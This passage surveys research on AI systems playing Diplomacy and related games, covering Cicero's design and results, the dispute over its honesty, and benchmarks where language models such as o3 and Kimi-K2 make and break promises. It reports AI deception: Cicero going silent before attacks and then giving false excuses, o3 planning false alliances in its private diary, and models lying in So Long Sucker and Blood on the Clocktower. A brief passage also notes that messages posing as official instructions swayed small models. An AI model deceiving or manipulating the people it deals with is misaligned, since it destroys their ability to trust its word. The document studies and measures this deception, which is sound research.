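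The planning in step 1 protects Cicero from a weakness of pure imitation. The paper's supplement gives an example in which a model that only imitated people predicted a 94% chance that England would convoy an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium, though England had not agreed to this, and the model's prediction changed to an 85% chance of Belgium. Players in human games usually send such thanks after a real agreement, so the model treated the thanks as evidence of one. Cicero's planning also considers whether an order would benefit the player who gives it, which makes this trick much less effective.

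Cicero predicts what the sender of a message will do, not whether the message is a lie. In one example, Cicero is playing France and offers to end a fight with England. If England agrees and promises to withdraw, Cicero predicts an 85% chance that it will, and pulls its own fleet back. If England answers that it can't trust France, Cicero predicts an attack and attacks Edinburgh with the fleet. If England agrees only on condition that France empties Kiel and Holland, Cicero withdraws the fleet but leaves its armies where they are, because moving them would leave it too exposed.

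In Cicero's games against people, a filter made up of 16 classifiers rejected 53% of its draft messages as probable nonsense. Another filter checks for messages that contradict Cicero's planned orders. A third estimates how the recipient would react and removes messages that would hurt Cicero, such as one that tells a neighbour about a coming attack.

### Forty games on webDiplomacy

Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022. Its average score was 25.8%, while its 82 human opponents averaged 12.4%. The scores in each game add up to 100%, so Cicero's high scores also lowered its opponents' average, which makes the gap exaggerate its advantage. Cicero's average was about 1.8 times an equal share of 14.3%.

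Cicero was a strong player in the league, though not clearly the best. By average score it came 10th of 83 players, but six of the nine ahead of it had played only one game. Among the 19 players with at least five games, it came second, behind someone who averaged 35% over 11 games. It also won a small tournament within the league.

The format probably helped Cicero. Each negotiation lasted five minutes, and Cicero used a separate machine for its conversation with each opponent, so it could draft messages to all six at once, while a person had to write them one at a time. The short turns also left less time to make detailed plans and notice mistakes. In a test game without this time pressure, Cicero, playing Austria, asked Italy to move an army to Venice and later objected to the move. Italy's player, one of the researchers, pointed out that the move had been Cicero's idea.

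All the games ended after 1908, the eighth game year, and used sum-of-squares scoring. As in the Diplodocus tournament, many games probably stopped before one ally could win by betraying the other. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero considers only how a message will affect orders on the current turn, not how it will affect the relationship later. Longer games would probably expose this weakness more.

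Opponents couldn't see one another's usernames, and the researchers didn't tell them that a program was playing. This kept them from holding a grudge against Cicero from an earlier game or refusing to deal with it because it was a program. In earlier no-press experiments, several players said they had tried to identify the program so they could attack it.

### Better at tactics than at talk

A high score doesn't show whether Cicero won through negotiation or through good orders. To try to separate the two, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran 24 games for *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, each with two to four people and copies of Cicero in the remaining seats. Negotiations lasted ten minutes, and the people knew they were facing a program.

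Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. Since its copies filled 99 of the 168 seats, they would have won about 14 games even if everyone had been equally good. Twenty is still well above that. Cicero also finished with more centres on average than people did with every power:

| Power | Cicero | People | Cicero's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 7.9 | 1.0 | 6.9 |
| Turkey | 6.9 | 1.1 | 5.8 |
| Russia | 5.5 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
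| Germany | 6.3 | 4.7 | 1.6 |
| England | 3.8 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| France | 7.7 | 6.7 | 1.0 |
| Italy | 4.1 | 3.9 | 0.2 |

The averages for people are rough, because between 5 and 14 people played each power.

To measure the effect of talk, the researchers asked people to enter their planned orders before each negotiation. For Cicero, they used the orders it had already calculated. Software then translated the messages into orders, so the researchers could compare what players had planned, what they had said and what they finally did.

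They counted a commitment as broken when a player promised an order and didn't give it, and a persuasion as successful when a player suggested an order that another player hadn't planned but then gave.

| Sender and recipient | Messages with a broken commitment | Persuasion attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Person to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero to person | 0.8% | 10.9% |
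| Cicero to Cicero | 0.6% | 7.0% |

People were about twice as good as Cicero at persuading other people. This result is fairly solid, since 81% of the persuasions that the software detected were real. But people became good at recognizing Cicero during a game, so part of the gap may be due to them ignoring its suggestions because they came from a program. Cicero may have been more persuasive in 2022, when its opponents didn't know that one of the players was a program.

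The researchers also ran 180 games among seven copies of Cicero, only three of which could send messages. Depending on the game, those three wrote normally, could send only messages about orders, or had their messages replaced with random ones from old games. The best kind of message added 0.2 centres more than random messages did, with a margin of error from −0.5 to 0.9. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres.

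Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that Cicero wins mainly through strategy. Their evidence supports this, although games between copies of Cicero are a poor test of how much talk matters among strangers. Copies plan in the same way, so they can often anticipate each other without messages, as DORA's copies could.

Cicero seems to do worse without messages, even against copies of itself. In simulations reported in the supplement, a version that neither sent nor read messages scored 10.5% against six ordinary copies, below an equal share of 14.3%. Against six programs that imitated people, Cicero scored 32.0% when it could write and 13.7% when it couldn't. That difference probably exaggerates the value of talk, because the imitators were too easily won over by large numbers of friendly messages.

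### Whether Cicero could do without allies

Alliances can still matter even if Cicero wins without being very persuasive, because a player can benefit from an ally without persuading anyone. Suppose Italy has already decided to support a French army into Munich. A program playing France gains the centre if it predicts that support and orders the army to Munich. Wongkamjan and colleagues wouldn't count this as persuasion, because Italy never changed its plan.

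Cicero did exchange help with people in the 2022 league. Its makers compared its final orders with the ones it would have given at the start of each turn, before any messages. They also calculated what Diplodocus-High would have ordered in the same positions. These are averages per game:

| Orders | Supports given to other powers | Effective supports, given or received | Supports, given or received, that matched the other power's move |
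|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero, final | 6.9 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| Cicero, before messages | 5.8 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Diplodocus-High | 7.4 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| People in the same games | 6.9 | 1.7 | 3.5 |

Cicero supported other powers as often as people did, and its supports matched the other power's move more often after it had negotiated. The comparison probably understates the effect of negotiation, because it changes only Cicero's orders and keeps the ones everyone else gave after negotiating. A human player's offer of support therefore still counts in the "before messages" row if it happens to fit Cicero's orders.

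One and a half effective supports per game can make a difference, because a single one can decide who gets a centre. The figures also leave out neighbours' agreements not to attack, which may have helped Cicero more than their support did.

A proper test of whether Cicero needs allies would pit it against six people who all refused to cooperate with it. The 2024 games had at most four people at the table, so each copy of Cicero had at least two others that might help it when people wouldn't. Cicero's results count against the idea that a successful player has to be a gifted persuader, but they don't show that a player can succeed without help.

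### The dispute over Cicero's honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues say they made Cicero "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Their reason is that anything Cicero writes about its orders for the current turn starts from the orders it plans to give. Experts judged 93% of its draft messages consistent with its plan before filtering, compared with 83% for a version that was given the position but not the plan.

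Park, Goldstein and colleagues disagree, and in *AI Deception* (2024) they call Cicero "an expert liar" that betrayed other players and planned a fake alliance to trick one of them. Park told Courthouse News that the team had found many examples of Cicero systematically deceiving people.

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute retells an example in which Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany on an invasion of the North Sea, which England held. Cicero then offered England an alliance and promised to support it there. When England accepted, Cicero told Germany to go ahead because "England thinks I'm supporting him".

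A program that ties its messages to its plans can still mislead people, most simply by changing the plan. Suppose Cicero tells England that it will support England's fleet in the North Sea, and plans to do so. Germany then offers Cicero Belgium in return for attacking that fleet. Cicero recalculates and changes its orders, and because no rule makes it tell England, the change looks the same as a lie to England.

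Cicero's preference for keeping to what it has said is also weak. With the setting its makers used, it will abandon orders that the conversation made ten times as likely as an alternative if the alternative raises its expected final score by more than about 0.7 percentage points. A stab that gains one centre would often raise it by more.

Promises about later turns are even less tied to a plan. The planning part of Cicero chooses orders only for the current turn, and the intent for future turns comes from a model that imitates people. If Cicero offers Austria a long alliance against Turkey, it has no plan for next year and is writing what people tend to write in that position.

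Cicero can also mislead people by leaving things out. Markus Zijlstra, who helped develop it, describes in *AI Finds A Way* how it stopped writing to players it was about to attack. The language model drafted honest messages about the attack, but the filter rejected all of them because sending them would hurt Cicero. On the next turn, Cicero quite often apologized and said it hadn't seen the other player's message in time. Zijlstra thinks it learned this excuse from human players, who often use it after a silence. People frequently accepted the excuse and kept working with Cicero, which by then had a better position.

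The excuse was false, because Cicero takes in messages as they arrive. Linking messages to orders couldn't prevent it, since an apology for a late reply doesn't mention any orders. Cicero's makers had blocked one kind of lie, but in this case silence combined with excuses worked nearly as well.

A change of plan doesn't easily explain the North Sea example. If the messages came in the order described, Cicero had agreed on the attack before it wrote to England, and it later described England's mistake to Germany. But the messages alone don't show which orders Cicero was planning when it made the promise. In the league games, separate machines handled the conversations with England and Germany, so the two could have been working from different plans. England was deceived either way, but a record of the plan behind each message would show whether Cicero's promise contradicted its own orders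 at the time.

Much of the dispute depends on what counts as deception. Park and colleagues define it as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, which doesn't require an intention to lie. The silences and excuses that Zijlstra describes probably count under that definition. The makers' claim that Cicero was "largely honest" is reasonable if it means that Cicero usually told people the orders it was planning at that moment, but misleading if readers take it to cover what Cicero left out and the excuses it gave afterwards.

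The 2024 games give a rough idea of how often Cicero misled people, which striking examples can't do. Cicero broke commitments to people about half as often as people broke commitments to each other. But the software that flagged broken commitments could detect only promises of particular orders, so it would miss a false excuse or a vague promise of friendship. Only about half of the broken commitments it flagged were real. It also counted honest changes of plan as broken commitments, for both people and Cicero.

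Human players marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. These suspicions are weak evidence that Cicero lied more, because the players identified only 5 of the 45 lies that other people admitted telling them. They may also have mistaken some of Cicero's accidental contradictions for lies.

The people in these games also lied more to Cicero than to each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues give rates of 3.7% and 0.6%, but they divide both counts by all the messages that people sent. Dividing each count by the messages people sent to that kind of player gives about 5.3% for Cicero and 2.0% for people. The researchers suggest that players didn't expect Cicero to hold a grudge. If so, they treated it much as a deviator treats Kramár's trusting negotiators, which never punish a breach.

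### Advice and warnings for human players

Cicero's planning can also help people who are playing for themselves. In *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) turned this planning into an adviser called Pholus, which uses the board and the player's own messages to suggest orders, messages or both. They tested it in 12 games with 41 people, some of whom had never played before. On each turn, each player received one of these kinds of advice, or none, at random.

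Players gained the most centres when they received both kinds of advice. Suggested orders alone helped slightly, while players who received only suggested messages did worse than average. The effects were small. Players who got no advice did about 0.05 centres worse per turn. Random assignment makes the comparison fairer, but players may have used advice Pholus gave them on earlier turns.

With advice, beginners played at about the level of experienced players. In five games where beginners received both kinds of advice, only one beginner was eliminated, and in the other four games the beginners finished with more centres than they started with. This is encouraging, but five games are too few to show much about the size of the benefit. Copies of Cicero also played, and they won eight of the twelve games.

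People were selective about the advice they took:

| | Suggested orders accepted | Suggested messages accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 32.6% | 6.3% |
| Experienced players | 6.4% | 3.4% |

These rates understate the messages' influence, because players often reworded a suggestion instead of accepting it. At other times they rejected it for a better idea. In one game, Italy had taken Warsaw from Russia and expected to lose it. Pholus suggested answering Russia's complaint with excuses. The player instead asked Turkey to support the army in Warsaw, and the army held.

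Pholus also tended to recommend attacks on powers that the player wanted as allies. Gu and colleagues suspect this is because it proposes the orders Cicero would choose, so it is less useful to players willing to give up an immediate gain for an alliance. An adviser that took account of a player's longer-term aim, such as working with Germany until Austria is beaten, might help more.

In 2025, Wongkamjan and colleagues built a detector that uses Cicero's estimates to warn a player when another player's offer may be a lie. In the first test, its warnings were nearly always right, but it missed most of the lies, partly because the software made mistakes translating some proposals into orders. Correcting the translations by hand raised the share of lies caught from 24% to 30%.

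The researchers wanted warnings that would make a player think before relying on an offer. A language model that compared each message with the orders Cicero expected was much less suitable than the detector. One version flagged about 7% of the messages in the larger collection that included Cicero's games, and only 28% of those were deceptive. The detector flagged 1.4%, and 73% of those were deceptive. The language model tended to treat any difference from Cicero's prediction as a sign of lying, although a Diplomacy player usually has many reasonable orders to choose from.

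Human reviewers confirmed a warning if the sender's final orders broke the promise, so they would have counted an honest player who changed plans as a deceiver. This makes the 73% figure less reliable as a measure of lying. But a warning that a promise will probably be broken still helps a player decide whether to leave a border open, whatever the sender intended. The researchers haven't yet tested whether people who receive such warnings during a game make better decisions, or whether they also become too suspicious of honest allies.

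## Language models that play against one another

Cicero needed a separate planning program and almost 13 million human messages before it could negotiate. Since 2025, people have organized games among general language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, without training them for Diplomacy. These models write fluent offers and threats from the first turn. They are less reliable at giving orders that match what they have just written, so it is often hard to tell whether a model has betrayed an ally or made a mistake.

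### How a chatbot plays

A language model only reads and writes text, so it needs a program, called a harness, that describes the board in words and passes the model's orders to the game. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) present a harness that lets a 24-billion-parameter model finish a game for about a dollar.

The harness gives the model the position of every unit, the owner of each centre, the nearest enemy units and centres, and entries from the model's private diary. All seven players then send private or public messages over three rounds. Afterwards, each model writes a private summary of what the players agreed, the orders it plans to give and whether it plans to keep its agreements. It also rates every other power on a five-step scale from enemy to ally. Finally, it writes its orders. If an order is invalid, the model can try again, and if that fails,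 the unit holds.

The standard prompts give each model a single goal, to control 18 centres, and add that "nothing else will do". They include instructions to expand aggressively and avoid holding, but they don't mention draws, so the models begin the game much like Birsan's win-only players.

### France against six weaker models

To compare models, Duffy and colleagues had each one play France in 20 games against six opponents, all played by Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. Games ended in 1925 at the latest. The score adds up the years France survived, the centres it held at the end and, if it won, the years left before 1925. The published figures are consistent with counting years from 1900. On that count, France would score 35 for surviving to the end with ten centres, and 25 + 18 + 5 = 48 for winning with 18 centres in 1920.

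| Model playing France | Score |
|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 41.2 ± 3.1 |
| Kimi-K2 (Moonshot) | 40.6 ± 3.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 39.5 ± 2.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 39.0 ± 2.8 |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | 35.4 ± 2.1 |
| Mistral-Small (Mistral) | 31.1 ± 1.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B (Google) | 29.4 ± 1.0 |

A power that survived with an equal share of the 34 centres, just under five, would score about 30 points, so Gemma did about as well as an average power. The top models' margins of error overlap too much to rank them, but they clearly outscored the smallest models.

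The wording of the prompt also made a large difference. When Devstral-Small itself played France, it won three games out of ten with the original prompt and nine out of ten with one that said holding never wins. An aggressive prompt also turned a stronger model, GPT-5, "from a patsy into a formidable contender", according to *To Improve LLMs, Coach Them Like Athletes in an Arena* in Every, the online publication where Duffy first presented the project. A low score may therefore mean only that the prompt didn't suit the model.

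All these models date from 2025 or earlier. A newer but undated table, CodeSOTA's *Diplomacy Arena*, lists Gemini 3 Pro at 60% and o3 at 58%, but it omits who the opponents were and what the percentages measure, so readers can learn little from it about progress since then.

### Friendships and growing powers

As a power grows, the others rate it less favourably, as one would expect if they saw it as a threat, but its own ratings of them fall further. A model that dominates the board rates nearly everyone as an enemy, while the others stay closer to neutral about it. This differs from a blocking coalition, in which the rivals would turn against the leader. Claude Opus 4 was the one exception to the pattern, and Every says it became friendlier as it grew stronger.

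The other powers were friendlier to o3 than they usually were to a power of its size. Duffy and colleagues suspected that these friendships hurt o3's play by making it less likely to take centres from allies. To check, they reran the test without messages, and o3's lead over Kimi-K2 grew from 0.65 points ($p=0.79$) to 3.1 points ($p=0.021$).

The evidence that the lead changed is weaker than it looks. The lead grew by 2.45 points, but the two $p$-values imply a standard error of about 2.8 for that change, so it could easily be chance.

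If the change is real, it could have causes other than friendship. Kimi-K2 may have gained more from talking, since it often used threats to win concessions. Or negotiation may make it harder for a model to think. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SPIN-Bench*, tested models on planning problems, board games, a cooperative card game and Diplomacy. They found that extensive social interaction could make the reasoning of o1, an otherwise strong planner, less coherent. Messages also make the prompt longer, and Duffy and colleagues noticed that models gave fewer successful orders when the prompt contained more information. Leaving out the record of past orders helped Devstral-Small. This explanation fits o3 less well than weaker models, because o3 made hardly any more errors when it had more units to manage.

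### Broken promises

Duffy and colleagues also tracked the promises that four models made while playing France in eight games each. They used another language model, GPT-4o, as a judge. One copy searched the messages for promises and sorted them into four types, and a second compared each promise with France's orders that turn. The table gives the share of promises that GPT-4o classified as broken.

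| Model | Not to attack, or to protect | To stay out of a conflict | To join an attack | To support a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19% | 10% | 60% | 66% |
| Mistral-Small | 29% | 23% | 78% | 76% |
| Qwen3 | 34% | 25% | 62% | 74% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49% | 30% | 62% | 72% |

Across all types of promise, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest rate of broken promises, at 35%, and Kimi-K2 had the highest, at 51%. Part of that gap comes from the kinds of promises they made. Nearly half of Kimi-K2's promises were to join attacks, compared with a quarter of Gemini's. If Gemini had made the same mix of promises as Kimi-K2 but still broken each type as often as it did, it would have broken about 40%.

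Duffy and colleagues think the pattern shows some understanding of strategic trade-offs, because the models keep the promises that demand little of them and break the ones that would limit their freedom. But much of the pattern has a simpler explanation. A model can keep a promise of peace by doing nothing, but to keep a promise of support it must submit a valid order that names the ally's exact move. The game rejected 6% to 14% of the models' orders. A unit whose order fails holds its position, which is consistent with a promise not to attack but breaks a promise to give support.

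Invalid orders alone can't explain the high rates. If a model tried to keep every promise of support but got 14% of its orders wrong, it would break 14% of those promises, not 66% to 76%. However, the 14% is an average over all orders, including simple moves and holds, and supporting another power's unit is one of the hardest orders to get right. The harness makes it harder still, because it lists the supports that a player's units can give one another but leaves out supports for other powers and instructs the model to work those out itself.

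More recent models still lose track of the position in other games. *Age of LLM* (2026) reports on 54 matches among 15 models in a two-player war game where each side sees only part of the map. It attributes about 58% of illegal actions to mistaken beliefs about the state of the game. Diplomacy players see the whole board, so models should make fewer such errors there, but they still have to track seven powers and up to 34 units.

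The judge probably added its own errors. Its instructions were to count phrases such as "Let's" and "We should" as implicit agreements, and to include promises that depended on what the other player did. It checked only the orders for the current turn, so if France proposed to Italy that they take Munich next year, the judge might record a promise and mark it broken before it was due. It also counted any failure to give promised help as a broken promise, whatever the reason.

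Duffy and colleagues tested the judging by running GPT-4o on 50 messages at three settings. The runs agreed 84% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.5. Kappa measures how far agreement goes beyond chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. With $p_o=0.84$ and $\kappa=0.5$, chance alone would produce 68% agreement, so the judges' agreement was only halfway between chance and perfect. The judges were also the same model, and any mistake they shared would count as agreement. In the 2024 games with Cicero, only about half of the broken commitments that software flagged were real.

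The differences between the models are more informative than the overall rates. All four broke most of their promises to attack or give support, as one would expect if those promises were hard to carry out. They differed much more in how often they broke promises of peace or protection, from 19% for Gemini to 49% for Kimi-K2. Breaking a promise of peace usually takes a hostile order, so error is a less likely explanation, and Kimi-K2 probably betrayed other players more often.

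In one game, Kimi-K2, playing France, demanded that Italy pull back two armies and threatened war if it refused. Italy complied, and France moved an army into Tuscany as it had said it would. Three turns later, France used that army to invade Italy. The attack was plainly deliberate, as Kimi-K2 noted in its private reasoning that the army in Tuscany was in position to threaten Italy and could disrupt Italian holdings by moving on to Rome.

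Researchers could make the same check for every promise, because each model's private summary includes its planned orders and whether it will honour its agreements. The judge is prompted to compare only promises with orders, so the published rates don't take the summaries into account.

### Comparing the plan with the promise

Suppose Italy tells France that it will support the French attack on Munich. With a record of Italy's plan, the possible outcomes look like this:

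| Italy's private plan | Italy's order | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Support France | Supports France | Promise kept |
| Support France | Supports the wrong move | Mistake |
| Support France | Attacks France | Change of plan |
| Attack France | Attacks France | Planned betrayal |
| Attack France | Supports France | Planned betrayal, abandoned |

A count of broken promises lumps together the three middle rows. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, separated planned betrayals from changes of plan in games much simpler than Diplomacy. In each of ten rounds, five players privately wrote down what they intended to do and what they would announce. They then made their announcements one after another, chose their actions, and rated one another's trustworthiness. Each action was a single word or a number from 0 to 5, so a player was unlikely to break a promise by getting an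 order wrong.

One of the six games was the Diner's Dilemma, in which five people split a restaurant bill equally and each orders a cheap or an expensive meal. An expensive meal is always better for the person who orders it, because the others pay most of the extra cost. But everyone gets 3 points if all five order cheap meals, and only 2 if all five order expensive ones.

A broken promise isn't necessarily a betrayal, even when the player planned to break it. When five copies of GPT-5.2 played together, they broke 97% of their announcements, and five copies of Llama 4 Maverick broke 98%. In more than nine cases out of ten, the player's private plan already included the deviation. GPT-5.2 announced cheap meals and ordered expensive ones, while Llama did the reverse, so Llama's false announcements hurt nobody and its players ended up with about 3 points each instead of 2.

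How often the models broke their announcements also depended heavily on the game. Claude Opus 4.6 broke none in one game and 62% in another, while GPT-5.2 broke between 15% and 97%. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, where one player has to make a sacrifice or everybody loses, GPT-5.2 had planned to break fewer than one in twenty of the announcements it broke. It mostly seems to have changed its choice after receiving the other players' messages.

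These results show that models can plan to break their word, so it is hard to explain all the broken promises in Diplomacy as mistakes. But the rates from one game don't apply to another, so we can't use them to estimate what share of Duffy's broken promises were planned. The plans are also only text that a model writes when asked, and may not reflect what leads to its choice. The planning prompt has separate questions about what the model will do and what it will say, which may itself imply that the two can differ.

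Llama also did badly in mixed groups. When one copy of Llama played the Diner's Dilemma with four copies of Claude, it earned 0.02 points a round and they earned 2.62 each. With four copies of GPT-5.2, the figures were 0.82 and 2.37. Llama tended to follow the others' announcements as if they were binding, while the other models did not. Showing Llama all the other announcements first made its results worse. Kramár's honest negotiators had a similar problem, as they kept signing contracts with programs that broke them. In Duffy's Diplomacy games, Llama 4 Maverick also rated about 40% of its relationships more warmly than the other power did.

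In mixed groups, Claude and GPT-5.2 learned to be honest but not to cooperate. At first, both models usually announced cheap meals and ordered expensive ones. By the fourth round they truthfully announced expensive meals, and their trust in each other rose from about 1.3 to 4 on a five-point scale, but their earnings stayed at 2 points throughout. A Diplomacy player who reliably announces attacks would likewise be an honest but poor ally.

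### The schemer and the pacifist

The best-known claims about language models in Diplomacy come from the games that Every launched in June 2025. Every's *AI Diplomacy* lists 18 models and a limit of five messages per player per turn. Every's *Would Your LLM Ever Lie to You?* describes o3 as a master of false alliances, which it kept up for dozens of turns before a well-timed betrayal. The same article says the Claude models preferred peace even when that meant certain defeat. In Product Hunt's *AI Diplomacy*, the makers write that Claude 4 Opus refused to betray anyone.

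According to Firstpost's *What if chatbots do the diplomacy?*, which retells Duffy's account, o3 was by far the most successful model in 15 games. In its private diary, o3 wrote that it had deliberately misled Germany, played by Gemini 2.5 Pro, and was ready to "exploit German collapse". The diary is good evidence that o3 planned the deception rather than muddling its orders.

In another episode, o3 persuaded Claude to abandon its alliance with Gemini with the prospect of a four-way draw. o3 then eliminated Claude and won. Every's published rules describe a win at 18 centres and don't mention draws, so Claude may have changed sides for a draw that wasn't possible.

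Still, the makers chose these striking moments from games lasting up to 36 hours. The moments don't show how often o3 lied compared with the other models, or how often Claude kept its word when it could have gained by breaking it. Duffy later counted broken promises, but not for o3 or any Claude model.

Claude's reluctance to deceive also isn't fixed across versions. In the study by Shi and colleagues, five copies of the later Claude Opus 4.6 all broke their announcements in the first round of the Diner's Dilemma. The rate fell to 6% in the second round, after they had seen the results, and was between 12% and 28% in later rounds. The game, the instructions and the version of Claude all differed from Every's, so it isn't possible to say which of these explains the difference in behavior.

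### Games in which somebody has to be betrayed

So Long Sucker is a four-player game that the mathematician John Nash and others designed in 1950. Players need allies to survive, but only one can win. Allies can't settle for a draw, so every alliance that lasts long enough has to end in betrayal.

A series of 162 games in January 2026, described in the LessWrong post *So Long Sucker*, had four models play one another. The results reversed when the games got longer:

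| Model | Wins in short games (about 17 turns) | Wins in long games (about 54 turns) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B (OpenAI) | 67% | 10% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 9% | 90% |

The post concludes that short tests underestimate how well models can deceive. Gemini invented an "alliance bank" that made its lies look legitimate. But the project's own page, *SLS-Bench v1*, says that the models didn't all face the same opponents under the same conditions and that the rankings aren't rigorous. The reversal is large enough to be worth testing properly, though it may have as much to do with planning over many turns as with lying.

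One reader of the post objected that the rules require betrayal but not deception. A player could openly offer a deal that includes some chance of betrayal, and a partner might accept it because it was better than having no ally. Expert players might even do better by being honest. A high win rate in So Long Sucker therefore doesn't by itself show that a model is a good liar.

The project also tried to distinguish lying from talk that pays no attention to the truth, a distinction it takes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. *Deception Scales* classifies Gemini's deception as the first kind and GPT-OSS's as the second. The distinction matters in Diplomacy because a model can promise support without connecting the promise to any plan, which is neither a planned betrayal nor an honest mistake. The evidence is weaker for GPT-OSS, which never used the tool for recording private thoughts, so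 there was little record to check for plans that contradicted its messages.

The most recent models can deceive much more effectively. *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026) reports on 386 games of Blood on the Clocktower, in which a secret evil team tries to kill the good players before they identify and execute its leader. Each team was made up of copies of one model. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was the strongest. Its rating implies it would beat Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, about 92% of the time.

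In one of these games, an evil player proposed that its own leader accuse it. The good team executed that player, confirmed that it had been evil and came to trust the leader, who went on to win. Such a sacrifice takes close cooperation, and the weaker models of 2025 might not have managed it. But unlike allies in Diplomacy, the two players would win or lose together, so neither had any reason to betray the other.

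### Whether these games test a block

In one game that Every describes, Gemini 2.5 Pro, playing Germany, looked likely to win, so o3 organized a "stop Germany coalition". It also secretly protected Germany from elimination. The coalition stopped Germany from winning, but o3 then changed course and won the game itself. Birsan's advice to leaders similarly relies on the chance that players watching one rival will not notice another.

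In Duffy's main benchmark, the model under test plays France against six weaker opponents, all played by Devstral-Small. France is usually the power the others need to stop, so Devstral-Small would have to form the coalition, and the benchmark doesn't score its play. The benchmark therefore isn't designed to show whether a model will join a coalition against a leader.

The benchmark's score wouldn't reward France for joining a block either. A power that survives until 1925 with five centres gets 30 points whether nobody wins or another power reached 18 centres years earlier. Under draw-size scoring, the same power would get a share of the draw if nobody won and nothing if another power did.

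The prompts also discourage the orders needed to block a leader. Units in a stalemate line only hold or support one another, but the models' instructions describe holds as wasted orders and urge constant expansion. If several powers share the line, they also need to support one another's units, but the harness leaves those orders off its list. Devstral-Small's nine wins in ten games as France suggest that six copies of the same model rarely managed to stop a leader. The instructions may explain this better than any unwillingness to cooperate.

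Duffy and colleagues tested how easily a model can win over hostile opponents. They gave Turkey one turn of negotiations to change the minds of its six opponents, all played by Mistral-Small, which regarded it as an enemy. Lies worked in 11% of cases, and both lies and apologies did better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness. Messages that posed as official instructions could also work, so the results partly reflect how easily a small model follows instructions.

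Success in this test meant only that a power stopped rating Turkey as an enemy, and the power might still have attacked on its next turn. Turkey also had just four centres in the prompt, so its opponents weren't risking defeat by letting it go. Members of a real block have much stronger reasons to stay together, and stronger temptations to take each other's centres.

The same method could provide a much better test. Duffy's harness can replay a single turn 30 to 120 times for about one-eightieth of the cost of playing as many full games. Researchers could start from positions in which a leader has 15 or 16 centres and three rivals have enough units to hold a line. They could tell the models that a draw is better than a loss, let the game run for several turns, and record each player's plan before it makes any promises. For comparison, one copy of the model could command all three defending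 powers. If that copy holds the line and three separate players don't, the players have failed to cooperate. If the single copy also loses, the model probably couldn't find the line.
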